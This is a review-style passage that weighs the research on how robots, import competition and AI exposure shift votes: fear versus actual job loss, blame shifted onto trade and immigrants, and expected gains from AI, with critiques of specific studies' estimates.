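| Pennsylvania | 0.72 | 0.64 | 0.15 | −0.01 |
| Trump's electoral votes | 306 | 290 | 280 | 260 |

A candidate needs 270 electoral votes, so Clinton wins only in the last column, which removes almost all the new robots. That result depends on her carrying Pennsylvania by 0.01 percentage points. If the estimated effect of robots were about 2% smaller, Trump would keep Pennsylvania and win by 280 to 258. The standard error is 29% of the estimate, so the data are far too imprecise to show who would have won in that scenario.

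With the plain regression estimate of 0.5 instead, removing 95% of the new robots would flip Michigan to Clinton, but Trump would still lead by about 0.3 points in Wisconsin and 0.4 in Pennsylvania and win with 290 electoral votes. The exercise also holds everything else fixed, although a car plant that bought no robots might have moved production abroad or closed. Frey and colleagues ask readers to interpret it carefully. Their evidence is much stronger for a modest shift towards Trump in robot-exposed counties than for the claim that robots decided the election.

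It is also weaker evidence about losses than their language suggests. They conclude that "victims of the robot revolution" are more inclined to vote for radical change, but their data cover counties, not the people who lost work. For evidence of economic damage, they rely on Acemoglu and Restrepo's work on the 1990s and early 2000s and assume that robots installed between 2011 and 2015 had the same effect on jobs.

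### Chinese imports as a comparison

Import competition is a useful comparison because its damage to employment is well documented. China's share of world manufacturing exports rose from 4.8% in 2000 to 15.1% in 2010. American plants closed, and regions that made competing goods suffered large and lasting job losses.

In *Importing Political Polarization?*, Autor, Dorn and colleagues (2020) compared a congressional district at the 75th percentile of import exposure with one at the 25th. Between 2002 and 2010, the probability of electing a Republican rose by 11.8 percentage points more in the more exposed district. Turnout also rose by 2.6 points more there, so in this case economic trouble seems to have led more people to vote.

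The 11.8-point effect is on winning seats, not on vote share. Across all districts, import exposure had no clear effect on the Republican vote share, and the estimate is slightly negative. Autor and colleagues suggest that Republicans gained in closely fought districts and lost ground in safe ones. A party that goes from 49% to 51% in one district and from 70% to 66% in another wins an extra seat with a lower average share. However, none of the separate vote-share estimates is precise, and the effect on winning is only just statistically significant at the usual level. In presidential elections, where every county chooses between the same candidates, the more exposed counties did shift towards the Republican.

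A Republican advantage in winning congressional seats appears in 2010 and persists through 2016, but there is none in 2004, 2006 or 2008. By 2010 the steepest rise in Chinese imports was over and the job losses had accumulated, so the delay is consistent with the view that voters react to damage already done. It is also consistent with other explanations, because 2010 was the first midterm election after the financial crisis and the year many members of the conservative Tea Party movement entered Congress.

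Import exposure helped conservative Republicans in counties with a non-Hispanic white majority. In other counties it helped liberal Democrats, raising their chance of winning by 21.5 points over the full period. Moderate Democrats lost the most. If local job losses caused these changes, they did not by themselves determine which way people voted. Autor and colleagues call their overall evidence of a political realignment "strong though not definitive", and splitting the data by race adds to the risk of a chance finding.

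### Layoffs with a date and a place

An import-exposure score, like the score for robots, is calculated from a formula. Yotam Margalit's *Costly Jobs* (2011) gets closer to actual loss by using plant-level records of American workers harmed by foreign competition. He found that the sitting president lost more votes from local job losses caused by foreign competition, particularly offshoring, than from those with other causes. Between 2000 and 2004, this loss of votes was smaller where the government had approved more of the affected workers for retraining and income support.

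Stephanie Rickard found a similar reaction to offshoring in Spain, where governing parties lost votes in places from which firms had moved production abroad. Rickard and Margalit start from events that had already affected particular communities, whereas some studies rely on offshorability scores.

These findings are among the better evidence for the loss view, although the party that loses votes is whichever one is in government, which need not benefit the radical right. Margalit's result on compensation is especially helpful because income support does not make the next plant less likely to close. If it softens the reaction, at least some of the anger was probably about lost income. But the support might also reassure a neighbour who still has a job, so the result does not rule out fear of future job losses.

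### How losses reach people who keep their jobs

Laid-off workers alone are too few to explain the European results. One standard deviation of regional exposure in the 2019 working paper is about 0.2 robots per 1,000 workers. If each robot eliminated six jobs, as in the US, 1.3 jobs would be lost per 1,000 workers. The radical right's gain of 1.8 points is 18 votes per 1,000. Even if everyone who lost a job switched to the radical right, they would account for less than a tenth of that gain.

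This calculation is rough because it uses an American figure and because regions that bought many robots in the last two years probably bought many before that, which makes their accumulated losses larger. But the gap is so wide that lost jobs and wages can explain the change in votes only if the losses affect many more people than those who are dismissed.

Wages are one way the effects of automation spread to other workers. A former assembly worker may apply to wait tables or drive a van. The people who already do that work then face more competition, and their pay rises more slowly or falls, even though no robot can do their job. Frey and colleagues describe an early case in Northamptonshire, where the local cloth industry could not compete with factories elsewhere in Britain. For decades, large numbers of former weavers sought farm work, which paid much less than weaving once had and could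 not employ them all.

The damage can also reach people with no connection to manufacturing, partly through public finances. Research that Autor and colleagues cite finds that tax revenue and house prices fell in the places most exposed to imports, while more residents claimed government benefits. A retired teacher there may see their house lose value and the local library cut its hours. Autor and colleagues suggest that this strain intensifies competition for public money, and that voters turn to the politicians they expect to favour their own group.

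That evidence concerns trade, however, and may not apply to robots. Imports can close a factory, whereas a factory that buys robots often does well. Italo Colantone, who co-wrote the European study, says in Bocconi University's press account that firms adopting robots are successful and in principle generate money that governments could redistribute. Local tax revenue might therefore stay steady even as some residents lose work. In the German research that Anelli and colleagues cite, new service jobs offset the manufacturing jobs lost to robots, but low- and medium-skilled workers still earned less.

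Automation can hurt young people without causing any layoffs. When a plant replaces retiring workers with machines, its current employees may all keep their jobs, while school-leavers end up in worse-paid work. Piero Stanig, another co-author, told Dolan (2022), in *Exposure to automation boosts support for the radical right, study finds*, that their measure includes young people who cannot find the stable manufacturing jobs that similar people could get a generation earlier. The man delivering parcels belongs to this group. His parents may also see his situation as a loss, although none of them has been laid off.

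Robots also weaken the unions that might have represented workers. Anelli and co-authors found in later research on 15 Western European countries that union membership fell in regions more exposed to robots, mostly because employment moved from unionised industries to less unionised ones. Stanig suspects that the decline of unions helps explain why the reaction to automation has favoured the right. Unions traditionally connected factory workers to left-wing parties, but a parcel driver may never meet a union representative.

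### Fear and loss in the same places

Through all these channels, material losses could plausibly move far more votes than one would expect from layoff figures. The main weakness of the evidence is that robots also frighten people in the places where they reduce jobs and wages, which makes it hard to separate the effect of fear from the effect of those losses.

The European surveys contain signs of both present loss and fear of future loss. In the working paper, higher exposure makes people less likely to have a permanent contract, and makes them think unemployment within the next twelve months is more likely. *Automation, workers’ skills and job satisfaction* argues that such fear is to be expected, because the arrival of robots in a local labour market makes it more likely that machines will replace some of its workers in future. An estimate of how robots change votes therefore combines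 the effects of fear and loss in unknown proportions.

One of the working paper's robustness checks gives some support to the idea that fear of automation shifts votes. Anelli and colleagues replaced predicted occupations with people's current jobs, which excluded everyone who was unemployed or outside the labour force. The coefficient for radical-right voting was almost unchanged, at 0.57 compared with 0.55, though it should have shrunk considerably if job loss explained the whole result. They take this to suggest that the threat of automation also affects workers who still have their jobs. But some of those workers may already have moved to a worse job or accepted lower pay, so although the check shows that the effect does not require unemployment, it does not show that fear alone can produce it.

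Another comparison in the paper gives only weak support to the view that votes move after jobs and wages are lost. The effect is 2.8 points with Frey and Osborne's technical scores for how easily machines could do each occupation, but 1.3 points with scores based on how workers in each occupation answered a 1997 survey question about technology and jobs. This difference doesn't show that what machines can do matters more than what workers believe, because the survey asked about the number of jobs in general, and workers' expectations could have changed a great deal by 2015.

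The European study does not claim to have isolated job losses that have already happened. In Dolan's article, Stanig describes the exposed as workers who "risk losing their job" because of robots, together with young people who cannot find the work they might once have had, so the group includes both people who may lose work and people who have already missed out on it. He also says that labour-market distress is one of several causes of radical-right success and not necessarily the main one. On this reading, the study measures vulnerability to automation, and its results are compatible with voters reacting to fear, to loss or to both.

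Comparisons between places can also miss the effect of fear. Frey and colleagues cite a 2017 survey in which 72% of Americans were worried about a future where computers and robots can do more human jobs. If such a worry moved votes by the same amount in every county, comparing counties would not detect it. The robot studies can therefore show that votes changed more where machines arrived, but they cannot rule out that the prospect of automation also moved votes elsewhere.

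## The view that voters blame trade and immigrants, not machines

The parties and candidates that gain votes where firms adopt robots seldom campaign against robots. Chaudoin and Mangini (2021) report in *Why Populists Neglect Automation* that by April 2020 Donald Trump had used the words "automation," "robot" or "technology" in 29 tweets and "trade" or "tariff" in at least 528. Many workers who feel threatened by machines seem to prefer a politician who promises tariffs and border controls to one who promises to do something about machines.

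On a third view, automation usually affects politics by making people poorer or less secure, which turns them against imports and immigrants. It can therefore change elections without becoming an election issue. A machine operator may believe that Chinese competition closed the production line when robots were the main cause, which researchers call misattributed blame. Another operator may know that robots were the main cause but think that keeping immigrants out is the best available way to protect the remaining jobs. Because the second operator already knows the cause, explaining automation would not change that view.

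### Automation risk and attitudes to outsiders

The main American evidence for this view comes from Wu's *Misattributed blame* (2021). Wu used the 2016 American National Election Studies, a large national survey, and assigned occupations to 2,652 respondents based on their own descriptions of their work. Wu then gave each occupation Frey and Osborne's estimate of its probability of automation. Among people in the labour force, the odds of a more restrictive answer on immigration are about 1.6 times as high at a probability of one as at zero, and the odds of stronger opposition to free trade agreements are about 1.4 times as high. There is no clear link with views on offshoring, perhaps because 70% of all respondents already wanted the government to discourage it.

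Those figures come from models that control for education, income, party, nationalism and ethnocentrism (how much warmer people feel towards their own ethnic group than towards others). Without these controls the coefficients are roughly twice as large, so about half of the raw pattern reflects how people in automatable jobs differ from others on these traits.

One objection is that these workers may be right about trade, since robots and imports often hit the same industries. Wu therefore repeated the analysis with people whose work faces almost no foreign competition, such as teachers, firefighters and restaurant servers. Automation risk still predicts their opposition to trade, about as strongly as in the original analysis. This answers the objection well for trade but less well for immigration, because a restaurant server may well compete with immigrants for work.

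The survey also did not ask who or what was to blame for lost jobs, so Wu infers blame from attitudes to trade and immigration. Direct questions give mixed results. When interviewers asked for the most important problem facing the country, only three of 3,650 answers mentioned automation or technology. But Frey and colleagues cite a 2014 poll in which more than a third of unemployed Americans who were able to work named automation as a prime reason for their situation. It seems that many people name automation as a cause when asked about it but rarely bring it up themselves.

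Voters who blame trade are also exaggerating a real cause of job losses. Daron Acemoglu and co-authors estimated that Chinese imports accounted for about 10% of the manufacturing jobs the US lost in the 2000s, or nearly 20% including indirect effects.

European data show a similar pattern for immigration. In *Jobs at risk*, Kaihovaara and Im compared workers in routine and offshorable jobs and found that automation risk matters far more than offshoring risk for attitudes to migration. If people blamed whatever threatened their jobs, workers in offshorable jobs should be more hostile to foreigners than those in routine jobs.

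In *Concerns About Automation and Negative Sentiment Toward Immigration*, Gamez-Djokic and Waytz (2020) measured worry about automation instead of using occupational scores, across 12 studies with 31,581 participants. Seven of the studies used American and European surveys from 1986 to 2017. People who thought automation was more harmful to workers also held more negative views of immigrants, even after adjustment for political ideology and views of other threats to jobs, such as inflation and offshoring. That adjustment makes it less likely that the pattern comes only from people who are gloomy about the economy in general.

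In a later experiment, participants chose which employees to lay off. Those whose company was automating laid off a larger percentage of immigrants than those whose company was restructuring, according to the Association for Psychological Science's *Automation Fuels Anti-Immigration Fears*. All of them knew the reason for the layoffs, so they weren't mistakenly blaming immigrants for them. The threat of automation seems to have made participants readier to protect their own group.

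Not all psychologists expect anxiety about robots to increase hostility to immigrants. *Could a rising robot workforce make humans less prejudiced* argues that it need not, citing the observation that people tend to fear one or the other but seldom both. Its examples are Barack Obama, who often warned about automation and never about immigration, and Trump, who did the reverse. The pattern may be less true of voters, since the surveys from three decades show the two concerns going together.

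Blame redirected at immigrants seems to explain some of automation's effect on radical-right voting, but not most of it. In *Automation, Culture, and Vote Choice*, González-Rostani (2022) estimated that automation risk raised the probability of a far-right vote by about 12 percentage points in 13 European countries between 2002 and 2016. Negative views of immigration accounted for about 3.5 of those points and nostalgia for about 1, leaving roughly 60% of the effect unexplained by either. This breakdown assumes that nothing unmeasured influences both attitudes and votes, which is hard to believe because voters often adopt the opinions of a party they already like. The 3.5-point estimate is therefore probably too high.

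### Layoff stories with different causes

Experiments can hold the job loss constant and change only its cause. Rafael Di Tella and Dani Rodrik gave Americans a newspaper-style story about layoffs at a manufacturing company and varied the cause between new technology, a fall in demand, bad management and production moving abroad. Respondents then chose between no government action, payments to the workers and protection from imports. Stories about trade produced strong demand for import protection, especially when the jobs went to a poorer country, while the technology story had fairly small effects. Bad management was the only cause that increased support for payments to workers.

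Chaudoin and Mangini separated two things that usually go together, whether machines or other workers replace people and whether the replacement is foreign. In September and October 2020, 3,154 Americans read an invented article about layoffs at a General Motors plant in Michigan. In one version the company replaced workers with machines that US firms had developed, and in another the machines came from firms in Europe and Asia. The remaining versions had the jobs moving to another US state or abroad. Respondents rated three policies from 0 to 100, and the study calculated how much of their total agreement went to each:

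Share for automation limits = limits ÷ (limits + tariffs + unemployment benefits)

The estimates for October are:

| Cause of the layoffs | Limits on automation | Tariffs | Unemployment benefits |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| US-made machines | 28.2% | 32.3% | 39.5% |
| Foreign-made machines | 30.5% | 32.0% | 37.4% |
| Jobs moved to another state | 29.4% | 32.8% | 37.7% |
| Jobs moved abroad | 29.8% | 33.8% | 36.4% |

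Respondents wanted more limits on automation when an article attributed layoffs to machines from a foreign maker, even though the same people lost the same jobs. The difference was statistically clear but only 2.3 points. Even when the article attributed the layoffs to American machines, respondents gave more weight to tariffs on cars than to limits on automation. Some of this may be due to inattention, since only 63% could identify the cause of the layoffs at the end of the survey.

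Overall support for government action also depended on why jobs were lost. Total agreement was about 182 out of a possible 300 when jobs moved to another state, and about 10 points higher when they moved abroad. Neither kind of automation raised total agreement.

Chaudoin and Mangini attribute this view to economic nationalism, a wish for the country to produce for itself and depend less on others, and reject the idea that voters are confused. To an economic nationalist in the US, imports both destroy jobs and make the country dependent. American automation also destroys jobs, but it strengthens an industry in which the US leads. A tariff therefore protects jobs and reduces dependence, while a limit on robots protects workers but harms American technology firms. Benefits for the unemployed avoid that conflict, which would explain why their share is largest when the machines are American.

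Another experiment seems to favour the confusion account. Ladreit (2022), in *Automation and Public Policy Preferences*, told 2,977 Americans about a food company laying off 20% of its staff. Some read that machines would replace the workers, and a control group was given no reason. On average, naming automation made no difference to support for tariffs or immigration limits. But in the control group, respondents who said a robot had once displaced them supported both policies more than others did, by 0.41 standard deviations on a combined index. Among those told about automation, the gap was 0.20 and not statistically significant. Ladreit concludes that misperceptions about the cause of job losses partly drive the turn against trade and immigration.

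The data are probably too weak to support this conclusion. The difference between 0.41 and 0.20 is about the size of its standard error, so chance could easily produce it. Another group, who first read that the US government was one of the most effective in the world, had a gap of only 0.05. That is better evidence of a real decline, but it combines the effects of two messages. The conclusion also has a logical problem, because people who say that a robot took their job are right about why they lost it. If they still want fewer immigrants, they look more like the operator who knows about the robots and wants protection anyway.

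Wu (2023) makes a similar argument in *Restrict foreigners, not robots*, claiming that people like technology and so try to protect domestic workers from it by restricting outsiders instead. Wu's experiment, as Ladreit summarises it, supports the third view less than the title suggests. Reading about automation had no average effect on support for trade or immigration restrictions, although responses differed by party, and it increased demand for limits on companies' use of new technology.

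### Why machines attract less blame

The experiments give some support to the idea that foreigners are easier to blame. People want more restrictions when the replacement is foreign, whether it is a robot or a worker, and a poor country provokes more protectionism than a rich one. In *Anti-Globalization Sentiment*, Bisbee and Rosendorff (2021) suggest that people who would struggle to find a similar job nearby are predisposed to resent outsiders, but that an import shock has to activate the resentment. Automation could therefore make workers more insecure for years, and a single factory closure that people can trace to imports could then lead them to blame foreigners.

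A second explanation is that people value what technology does for them. According to Wu, only 6.9% of Americans in a 2011 survey thought that more emphasis on technology would be bad. *Automation from the Worker's Perspective* (2024) surveyed more than 9,000 workers in nine countries and found that more of them reported potential benefits than potential drawbacks for their safety, pay and autonomy. In Ladreit's study, about 36% of people thought firms were justified in replacing people with robots, and naming automation as the cause of layoffs raised that share by 4.2 points.

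But imports also bring benefits, by making goods cheaper, and people still attack trade. People can also like technology and still want strict limits on it. Frey and colleagues cite a 2017 survey in which 85% of Americans favoured restricting machines to hazardous jobs. The benefits of technology may explain why few people oppose it in general, but they do not explain why so few candidates propose the restrictions that most respondents favoured.

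Perhaps voters repeat the explanations that politicians give them. People rarely agree on what caused a layoff. *Framing Layoffs* (Brutger and Guisinger 2021) notes that when General Motors announced plant closures in the US and Canada, financial outlets focused on the company's savings, while more political outlets contrasted the closures with Trump's promises to save American jobs. In the 2016 campaign, Hillary Clinton was the only major candidate to acknowledge automation as a challenge, and Wu found only six mentions of it on her campaign website.

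Opinion on trade moved with the parties. In 2014 Republicans and Democrats had similar, strongly positive views of free trade agreements. By 2017–18 more than two-thirds of Democrats still viewed them positively, but barely a third of Republicans did. Trump's campaign is a more likely cause than anything in the labour market, because imports had not suddenly begun to harm only Republicans. The political scientist Diana Mutz interprets white voters' opposition to trade in 2016 as fear about their group's position, which is close to the status account.

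Talking about automation may not be enough to make it an election issue, though. Borwein, Bonikowski and colleagues (2024), in *Who Can Assert Ownership Over Automation*, point out that a promise to protect workers from technological change may appeal directly to their economic concerns, and that parties have a growing incentive to take up the issue. But Heinrich and Witko, in *Technology threats to employment, issues and candidate and party preferences*, found that a candidate who gives priority to jobs does not necessarily gain support, even among voters who know that automation threatens their own work. Politicians may ignore automation partly because they expect to gain little from discussing it.

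Voters may also doubt that governments can do anything about machines. A government can impose a tariff quickly, but it is less clear what it could do about software. In *Structural Shocks and Political Participation in the US*, Chugunova, Keller and Samila (2023) compared the effects of robots and import competition on federal elections from 2000 to 2016. The two had similar effects on incomes, but turnout fell in counties more exposed to robots and not in those more exposed to imports. A survey experiment in the same study linked this difference to people's differing beliefs about how effective government action would be. This suggests that some of the discontent is not directed at immigrants or trade, and that some workers stop voting.

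### Looking for fear in the wrong place

In Wu's data, automation risk did not predict attitudes to technology, which Wu measured by support for government spending on science and engineering. It did predict the same respondents' views on immigration and trade, which suggests that the threat had political consequences. A researcher looking for an anticipation effect would have missed this by asking only about technology.

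The results also help show whether people react to expected or actual losses. Wu separately measures how automated each occupation already is. Among people in the labour force, being in a more automated occupation has no clear link with views on immigration and is associated with more support for free trade, while a higher risk of future automation is associated with hostility to both. Most of these workers have kept their jobs through earlier automation, and some probably gained from it. Their hostility is therefore linked to the automation they may face in future, as the fear view predicts.

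Among people who are unemployed or have left the labour force, past automation of their old occupation predicts opposition to trade and immigration. Wu cannot tell when or why they stopped working, and some will have retired willingly. But we would expect this pattern if losing a job to automation also led people to blame trade and immigrants instead of machines, so the shift in blame could follow either the fear of losing a job or the loss itself.

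The argument can become impossible to refute if researchers count all hostility to immigrants among routine workers as disguised fear of machines, since that hostility has many sources. Experiments should be able to test the argument, but the average respondent in Ladreit's and Wu's experiments did not become more hostile after reading about automation. Axios' *Automation, immigration and fear* (2019) reports that Baobao Zhang got the same null result in three studies. Defenders of the idea that voters misattribute blame can fairly reply that an article naming the true cause prevents the mistake they describe. But this reply does not help the version in which people knowingly choose substitutes to blame, because they should still do so after reading such an article. The best evidence for that version is the choice to lay off immigrants in Gamez-Djokic and Waytz's experiment, though participants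 there were deciding whom to dismiss from an imaginary company, not how to vote.

### Whether AI companies could become the target

AI may be easier to blame than industrial robots, because it has famous companies and executives who appear on the news, while few voters could name a robot maker. *Attitudes Toward Artificial Intelligence (AI) and Globalization*, an experiment by Magistro, Borwein and colleagues (2025) with 6,000 people, finds that attitudes to AI and globalization have common foundations, so a backlash against AI like the one against trade is at least possible.

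Naming a company probably isn't enough to make people favor limits on automation. Chaudoin and Mangini's article about American automation credited the technology to Cisco and showed a picture of its headquarters, yet limits on automation received a smaller share of support there than in any other version. But few people have strong feelings about Cisco. Di Tella and Rodrik's story about bad management may be a closer guide to how people would react to an executive they dislike. It gave readers someone in their own country to blame, and they wanted more help for the workers. If people came to blame AI executives in the same way, they might demand compensation more than restrictions.

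The layoff experiments are also a limited guide to AI because they concern factories. Chaudoin and Mangini chose a car plant because most political talk about trade and automation is about such places, and they suggest studying white-collar work next. A marketing assistant replaced by a chatbot may find it harder than a factory worker would to blame immigrants or trade. Some politicians nevertheless treat automation and immigration as separate subjects. UnHerd (2025) quotes the economist Justin Wolfers on Vice President JD Vance, who welcomes robots that do work Americans don't want but objects to immigrants who do it.

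Economic nationalism also implies that the reaction to automation will differ between countries. Most of the best-known AI companies are American, so Americans who want their country to lead in technology have a reason not to restrict them. For French or Canadian voters, the same products are foreign, and Chaudoin and Mangini's respondents were most willing to limit automation when the machines were foreign-made. Chaudoin and Mangini expect Americans to become more willing to limit automation if more of the technology comes from China, and think this could extend to American automation too. GZERO Media's *When Chinese robots replace service jobs* makes a similar point about hotels, where guests can see both the robot at the front desk and the foreign brand on it.

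## The view that workers exposed to AI expect to gain from it

Many office workers have benefited from new technology over the past thirty years, but the three views so far all assume that it harms the workers it affects. An accountant who moved from paper ledgers to spreadsheets could serve more clients and earn more. If accountants now expect AI to do the same for them, exposure to it should make them more content with the way things are, and so more likely to vote for established parties.

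### Pay rises from computers

The best evidence that technology can have this effect comes from Gallego, Kurer and Schöll (2022), in *Neither Left Behind nor Superstar*. They used UK household panels to follow about 61,000 people of working age between 1997 and 2017, and measured how far each industry had digitalized:

Digitalization = value of the industry's computers, communications equipment, software and databases ÷ number of employees

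They then compared each worker across the years that person spent in one industry. This removes the effect of anything fixed about the person or the industry, such as a banker's upbringing or the high pay in banking.

Another £1,000 of digital equipment per employee raised a graduate's take-home pay by about 40p an hour, or £768 a year. Workers without qualifications lost about 16p an hour, and their chance of being unemployed at the next interview rose slightly, from about 3.3% to 3.5%. Gallego and colleagues count 61% of workers as winners. This group includes people whose highest qualification was A-levels, the exams British pupils take at 18. Their pay rose a little, but so did their risk of unemployment. About 20% of workers clearly lost.

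The political effects followed the same pattern as the effects on pay. The same £1,000 raised both graduates' turnout and their support for the Conservatives by about 0.6 percentage points. Support for the populist UK Independence Party rose among workers with no qualifications, but they made up only about 4% of the sample and the estimate is very imprecise. Investment in other kinds of capital had none of these effects, so the results for graduates are unlikely to be explained simply by their working in industries that were doing well.

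Gallego and colleagues also report that graduates became 1.5 points more likely to support whichever party was in government, though I trust that figure less.

Before May 2010, when Labour governed, digital equipment raised graduates' support for Labour by 0.45 points. After that, it raised their support for the Conservatives by 0.63 points, and neither estimate is clearly different from zero. Some of the gap between these numbers and 1.5 may be due to the Liberal Democrats, who shared power until 2015, and some may be due to the change of government. A banker who has always backed the Conservatives became a supporter of the governing party in May 2010 without changing their views. If such people are common in the industries that digitalized fastest, their switch is counted as an effect of technology.

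Van Overbeke's *It's the robots, stupid* reports anti-incumbent voting among at-risk workers, though less of it among those with more education. Both findings, especially the second, give some independent support to the idea of an incumbency effect.

However, the British graduates' votes moved after they had already received their pay rises, which parallels the view that votes move after losses. Their case shows that technology can benefit mainstream parties, but not that expecting a gain is enough to move votes.

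### Expecting a gain from AI

Lall (2026) argues in *The Political Economy of Artificial Intelligence* that the workers most exposed to AI tend to expect better pay and prospects because they think it will make them more productive, even though many people fear that it will destroy jobs on a large scale. People who expect to earn more have less to gain from redistribution, so they should move away from parties that promise it.

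Lall tests this view with survey data and original experiments from Western Europe. Workers in occupations more exposed to AI are less supportive of redistribution and the left, and more supportive of the mainstream right. Unlike workers exposed to robots, they are also less supportive of the populist right. Lall points out that populist-right parties increasingly favour welfare spending, so workers who want less redistribution have a reason to avoid them too.

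The argument holds only while workers think the extra pay outweighs the extra risk. An earlier version, *The Political Economy of Artificial Intelligence* (2025), put this condition in terms of wages alone. The 2026 version adds that the risk of losing work must not rise to match. An invented example shows why the addition matters. A credit analyst earns £40,000 and expects AI to raise this to £44,000, but would have only £15,000 a year after losing the job. If p is the added chance of losing it:

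Expected income = (1 − p) × £44,000 + p × £15,000

At a 5% risk, the analyst expects £42,550 and is better off with AI. At about 14%, the expected gain disappears, and an analyst who dislikes risk would want better unemployment insurance at a risk well below that. A few alarming months could raise the analyst's estimate of the risk from 5% to 20% without any layoffs at the bank. The optimism Lall describes is therefore also an expectation, and it could reverse as quickly as any other.

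People who expect to gain from AI may still support redistribution. An analyst may think AI will be good for analysts and bad for clerks, and want the government to help the clerks. Inglese found that British students heading for AI-exposed occupations became more favourable to redistribution after ChatGPT appeared, perhaps because they did not yet have a job in which AI could make them more productive.

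### AI hiring and the Democratic vote

The most striking claim for this view comes from the United States. Antoniades, Balcazar and colleagues (2025), in *The Electoral Consequences of AI Adoption*, compared the presidential elections of 2020 and 2024 and concluded that AI helped the Democrats. They used job advertisements collected by the data company Lightcast and counted those that asked for AI skills, by county and occupation, then combined them with each county's mix of occupations in about 2009:

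AI shock = Σⱼ (change in the AI share of vacancies in occupation j) × (share of the county's workers in occupation j)

Suppose analysts are 5% of a county's workers, and the share of analyst vacancies asking for AI skills rises from 1% to 3%. Analysts then add 0.05 × 2 = 0.1 percentage points to the county's score, which is roughly one standard deviation. Antoniades and colleagues associate a difference of that size with a Democratic vote share 3.4 points higher than in otherwise similar counties in the same congressional district.

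One of two proposed explanations is economic voting, in which people reward the government for a good economy. A firm hires staff with AI skills, the new staff spend money locally, other businesses take on workers, and a moderate voter gives the president's party some of the credit. Committed partisans seldom change sides, so the effect should come from moderates. The survey evidence is consistent with this. Where AI hiring grew, moderates were less likely to be unemployed, thought better of the economy and approved more of President Biden. The effect on votes was also larger in Republican strongholds (about 5 points) than in Democratic ones (about 2).

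The other explanation is that AI jobs attract graduates, who lean Democratic, so their arrival makes the local electorate more Democratic without anyone changing their mind. In Democratic areas, the proportion of graduates did rise with AI hiring.

Changes in who lives in a county look too small to produce even the 2-point effect. If 60% of a county's 1,000 voters were Democrats, it would take 250 newcomers who were 70% Democratic to raise the Democratic share to 62%. That is 25% growth, but the fifth of counties with the most AI hiring grew by only about 2% between 2020 and 2024. People also move out, but newcomers would still have to replace 200 of the original voters to have the same effect.

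Antoniades and colleagues' own data on movers also count against the explanation, which requires people who moved to districts with more AI hiring to be both better educated and more likely to be Democrats than other movers. They followed about 5,900 people between 2020 and 2024 and found that those who moved to such districts were better educated than other movers but no more likely to be Democrats.

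### How much the American result can bear

The measure records hiring, and a county where firms advertise for AI specialists may have few workers who fear replacement. It is also a doubtful measure of prosperity. Antoniades and colleagues describe it as the part of labour-market tightness, the number of vacancies per job seeker, that is due to AI. But job seekers cancel out of the formula:

(AI vacancies ÷ job seekers) ÷ (all vacancies ÷ job seekers) = AI vacancies ÷ all vacancies

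If a county has 10 AI vacancies out of 1,000 one year and 10 out of 500 the next, its score doubles even though its total number of vacancies has halved.

The list of AI skills is also broad. It includes Kubernetes, which runs software across many servers, and Splunk, which searches computer logs. Many people use both without working on AI. The results are similar when the count includes more software jobs, but that does not show that AI explains them.

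A Democrat was president from January 2021, so economic voting and a shift to the left would both have raised the Democratic share. Antoniades and colleagues accept that the incumbent's party was a coincidence. If economic voting is the main channel, the same hiring boom under a Republican president should help Republicans.

They also ran the analysis for 2016 to 2020, before companies had adopted AI widely, when there should be no effect. The effect on vote share is small and could be due to chance. But the probability of Democrats winning over a county rises by 2.7 points, which is statistically significant and more than 40% of the 6.4-point effect in the main analysis. Some of these counties may already have been moving towards the Democrats for other reasons.

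The main estimate is so large that it is hard to believe. In a county with 50,000 voters and 5,000 advertised jobs, a rise of 0.1 percentage points in the AI share of vacancies means five more AI advertisements, and the estimated shift of 3.4 points means 1,700 votes, or 340 per advertisement. AI hiring is more likely a sign that a place was changing in other ways. Antoniades and colleagues control for many such changes, including robots, Chinese imports, Covid-19 and education. However, they use changes in hiring within the county itself, while most shift-share studies use national changes in an industry. Anything local that attracts both AI employers and Democratic voters, such as a growing university, can therefore affect the result.

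There may also be a problem with the election data. The paper's summary statistics show the Democratic share rising by an average of 5 points per county between 2020 and 2024, and by 71 points in one county, although Donald Trump gained ground in most of the country. The 2020 and 2024 results come from different sources, so they may not match. Comparing counties within a district would remove an error shared by the whole district, but not one that varied from county to county.

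The direction of the result is still plausible, because voters often reward governments for local growth and early AI hiring probably did go to places that were doing well. But the 3.4-point figure should not serve as an estimate of AI's effect on votes, and it provides no evidence about votes cast in expectation of AI.

### Graduates who expect to lose

Some educated workers worry about losing their jobs to automation, and there is evidence that the populist right benefits from this worry. *Technological vulnerability among the higher-educated* (Knotz 2025) uses a survey of 27 countries that asked people how likely a robot, software, an algorithm or AI was to replace their job within five years. About a third thought it likely, and graduates were about as worried as everyone else.

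Graduates who felt at risk were about 3 points more likely to support the populist right than graduates who did not. Their support for left parties was about 2 points lower, although that difference could be due to chance. Among people without degrees, feeling at risk made no clear difference overall. Among the least educated, Knotz found that those who felt at risk were more likely to support the populist right if their household income was higher. That fits the status account, in which feeling at risk moves people toward the populist right only if they have something to lose.

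The graduates who felt at risk also wanted more compensation, such as generous unemployment benefits. They supported the populist right more, even though people in Knotz's data who want compensation are generally less likely to support it. Knotz suspects that feeling threatened makes people more authoritarian, but the survey had no questions that could test this.

This comes closer to showing anticipation than any result based on occupational scores, because people stated what they expected. But it comes from one survey at one time, and someone who already supports a populist party may take a darker view of the future in general, including their own job. The result also fits poorly with Borwein and co-authors' finding that people who feared technology would harm them personally tended to vote for the left.

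Padilla's *How does AI occupational exposure impact workers' political behaviour?* measures workers' exposure to AI instead of their fear of it. It scores occupations by how much their tasks overlap with the capabilities described in AI patents, and applies the scores to European Social Survey data from 26 countries. Workers in more exposed occupations are more likely to support the radical right. Padilla attributes this to falling trust in politics and to workers blaming migration for the effects of technology. The same surveys measured both attitudes and party support, so the attitudes could just as well result from supporting a radical-right party.

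### Why the studies disagree

| Study | What it measures | Who benefits |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Gallego and colleagues | Digital equipment per worker in the UK | Conservatives, among skilled workers |
| Lall | AI exposure of occupations in Western Europe | Mainstream right |
| Antoniades and colleagues | AI hiring in US counties | Democrats, then in office |
| Knotz | Graduates' own sense of risk in 27 countries | Populist right |
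| Padilla | AI exposure of occupations in 26 European countries | Radical right |

Lall and Knotz can both be right. Suppose a third of the graduates in an exposed occupation fear for their jobs, and 11% of this group support the populist right, compared with 8% of the other graduates. Average support in the occupation is then 9%. If average support in less exposed occupations is 12%, exposure is associated with lower support for the populist right even though fear raises it.

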